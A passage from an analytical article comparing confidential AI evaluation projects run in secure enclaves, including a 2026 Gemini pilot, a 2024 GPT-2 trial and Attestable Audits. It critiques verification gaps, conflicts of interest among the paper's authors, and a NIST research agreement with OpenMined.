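Trask and colleagues also conclude that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing overhead, are now the main bottleneck. This is plausible, but their only supporting timings come from the 2024 trial with GPT-2. They don't say how many weeks the lawyers and engineers spent on the Gemini pilot, which would have been the most useful number for the next evaluator.

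The paper's diagram shows the enclave sending "aggregate metrics" to the evaluator, but in the test, AVERI decrypted the model's full answers and its staff graded them. The answers revealed little, because anyone can buy answers from the same model. For an unreleased model, however, Google would probably want an automatic grader in the enclave and a much smaller output, and the pilot doesn't show how well either would work.

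The paper does not mention a published hash of the weights or a comparison with the version that Google's customers use, so the results apply to whichever weights Google loaded. The paper also identifies the test loosely, referring to version 1.0 of the benchmark in one place and to the hazard definitions of version 1.4 in another. A signed plan with a hash of the prompts would have removed this ambiguity.

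Trask and colleagues begin their paper by citing a 2025 study, which found that one company tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best. A developer could do the same with double-blind tests, and the paper doesn't describe a public log of launches that would expose it.

Finally, all the published accounts of the pilot come from organisations that took part. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and the first author lists both Google and OpenMined. OpenMined also names Google among its early funders. These ties don't make the paper wrong, and its authors are frank about the gaps. But no outside security company has yet published an examination of the system like the one Trail of Bits made of WhatsApp's.

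### The agreement between NIST and OpenMined

In March 2026, five months before Google's announcement, OpenMined signed a research agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential. They will use PySyft and its successors, and the results will inform voluntary standards.

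This is an agreement to do research, and the announcement doesn't mention enclaves or name a model, developer or test date. The announcement lists national security among the reasons for confidentiality, but its examples are measurements of how much AI helps workers. The agreement could still become important if it leads to a standard for who may verify an attestation, because the Gemini pilot shows how much depends on that choice.

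### The projects side by side

| | GPT-2 trial (2024) | Attestable Audits (2025) | Gemini pilot (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Anthropic, UK AI Safety Institute, OpenMined | Four researchers at Cambridge | Google, AVERI, MLCommons, Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined |
| Real secrets | None | None | Weights, part of the inference code, prompts |
| Hardware | AMD processor and one H100 | Amazon Nitro, no GPU | Intel processor and one H100 |
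| Host | Microsoft | Amazon | Google, also the developer |
| Verifier | Microsoft's and NVIDIA's services | Anyone, but with Amazon's key as the root of trust | Google's services |
| What came out | The result, to one researcher | Scores and signed records | Full answers, to AVERI; not reported for Singapore |
| What was measured | 28 minutes in total, 71 seconds of it for transfer and computing | Speed, cost and scores | No figures in the paper |
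| Main weakness | Visible architecture and evaluation code | Amazon as both host and hardware vendor | Google's control of the machine and its verification |

No published enclave test has yet taken place between rivals. AVERI and the Singapore institute do not sell models that compete with Gemini, and they worked with Google as partners. Pour Demain's white-box test used a model with public weights. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, but they tested each other's models in 2025 without an enclave. Two companies or governments may have run such a test in secret, but outsiders could not judge it.

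None of the three projects reports hiring anyone to try to steal the weights or the questions. The WhatsApp audit showed how many gaps outside specialists can find. A developer and evaluator who don't trust each other would learn more from a test attack on the Gemini set-up, with dummy secrets and a host that neither side controls, than from another successful run between partners.
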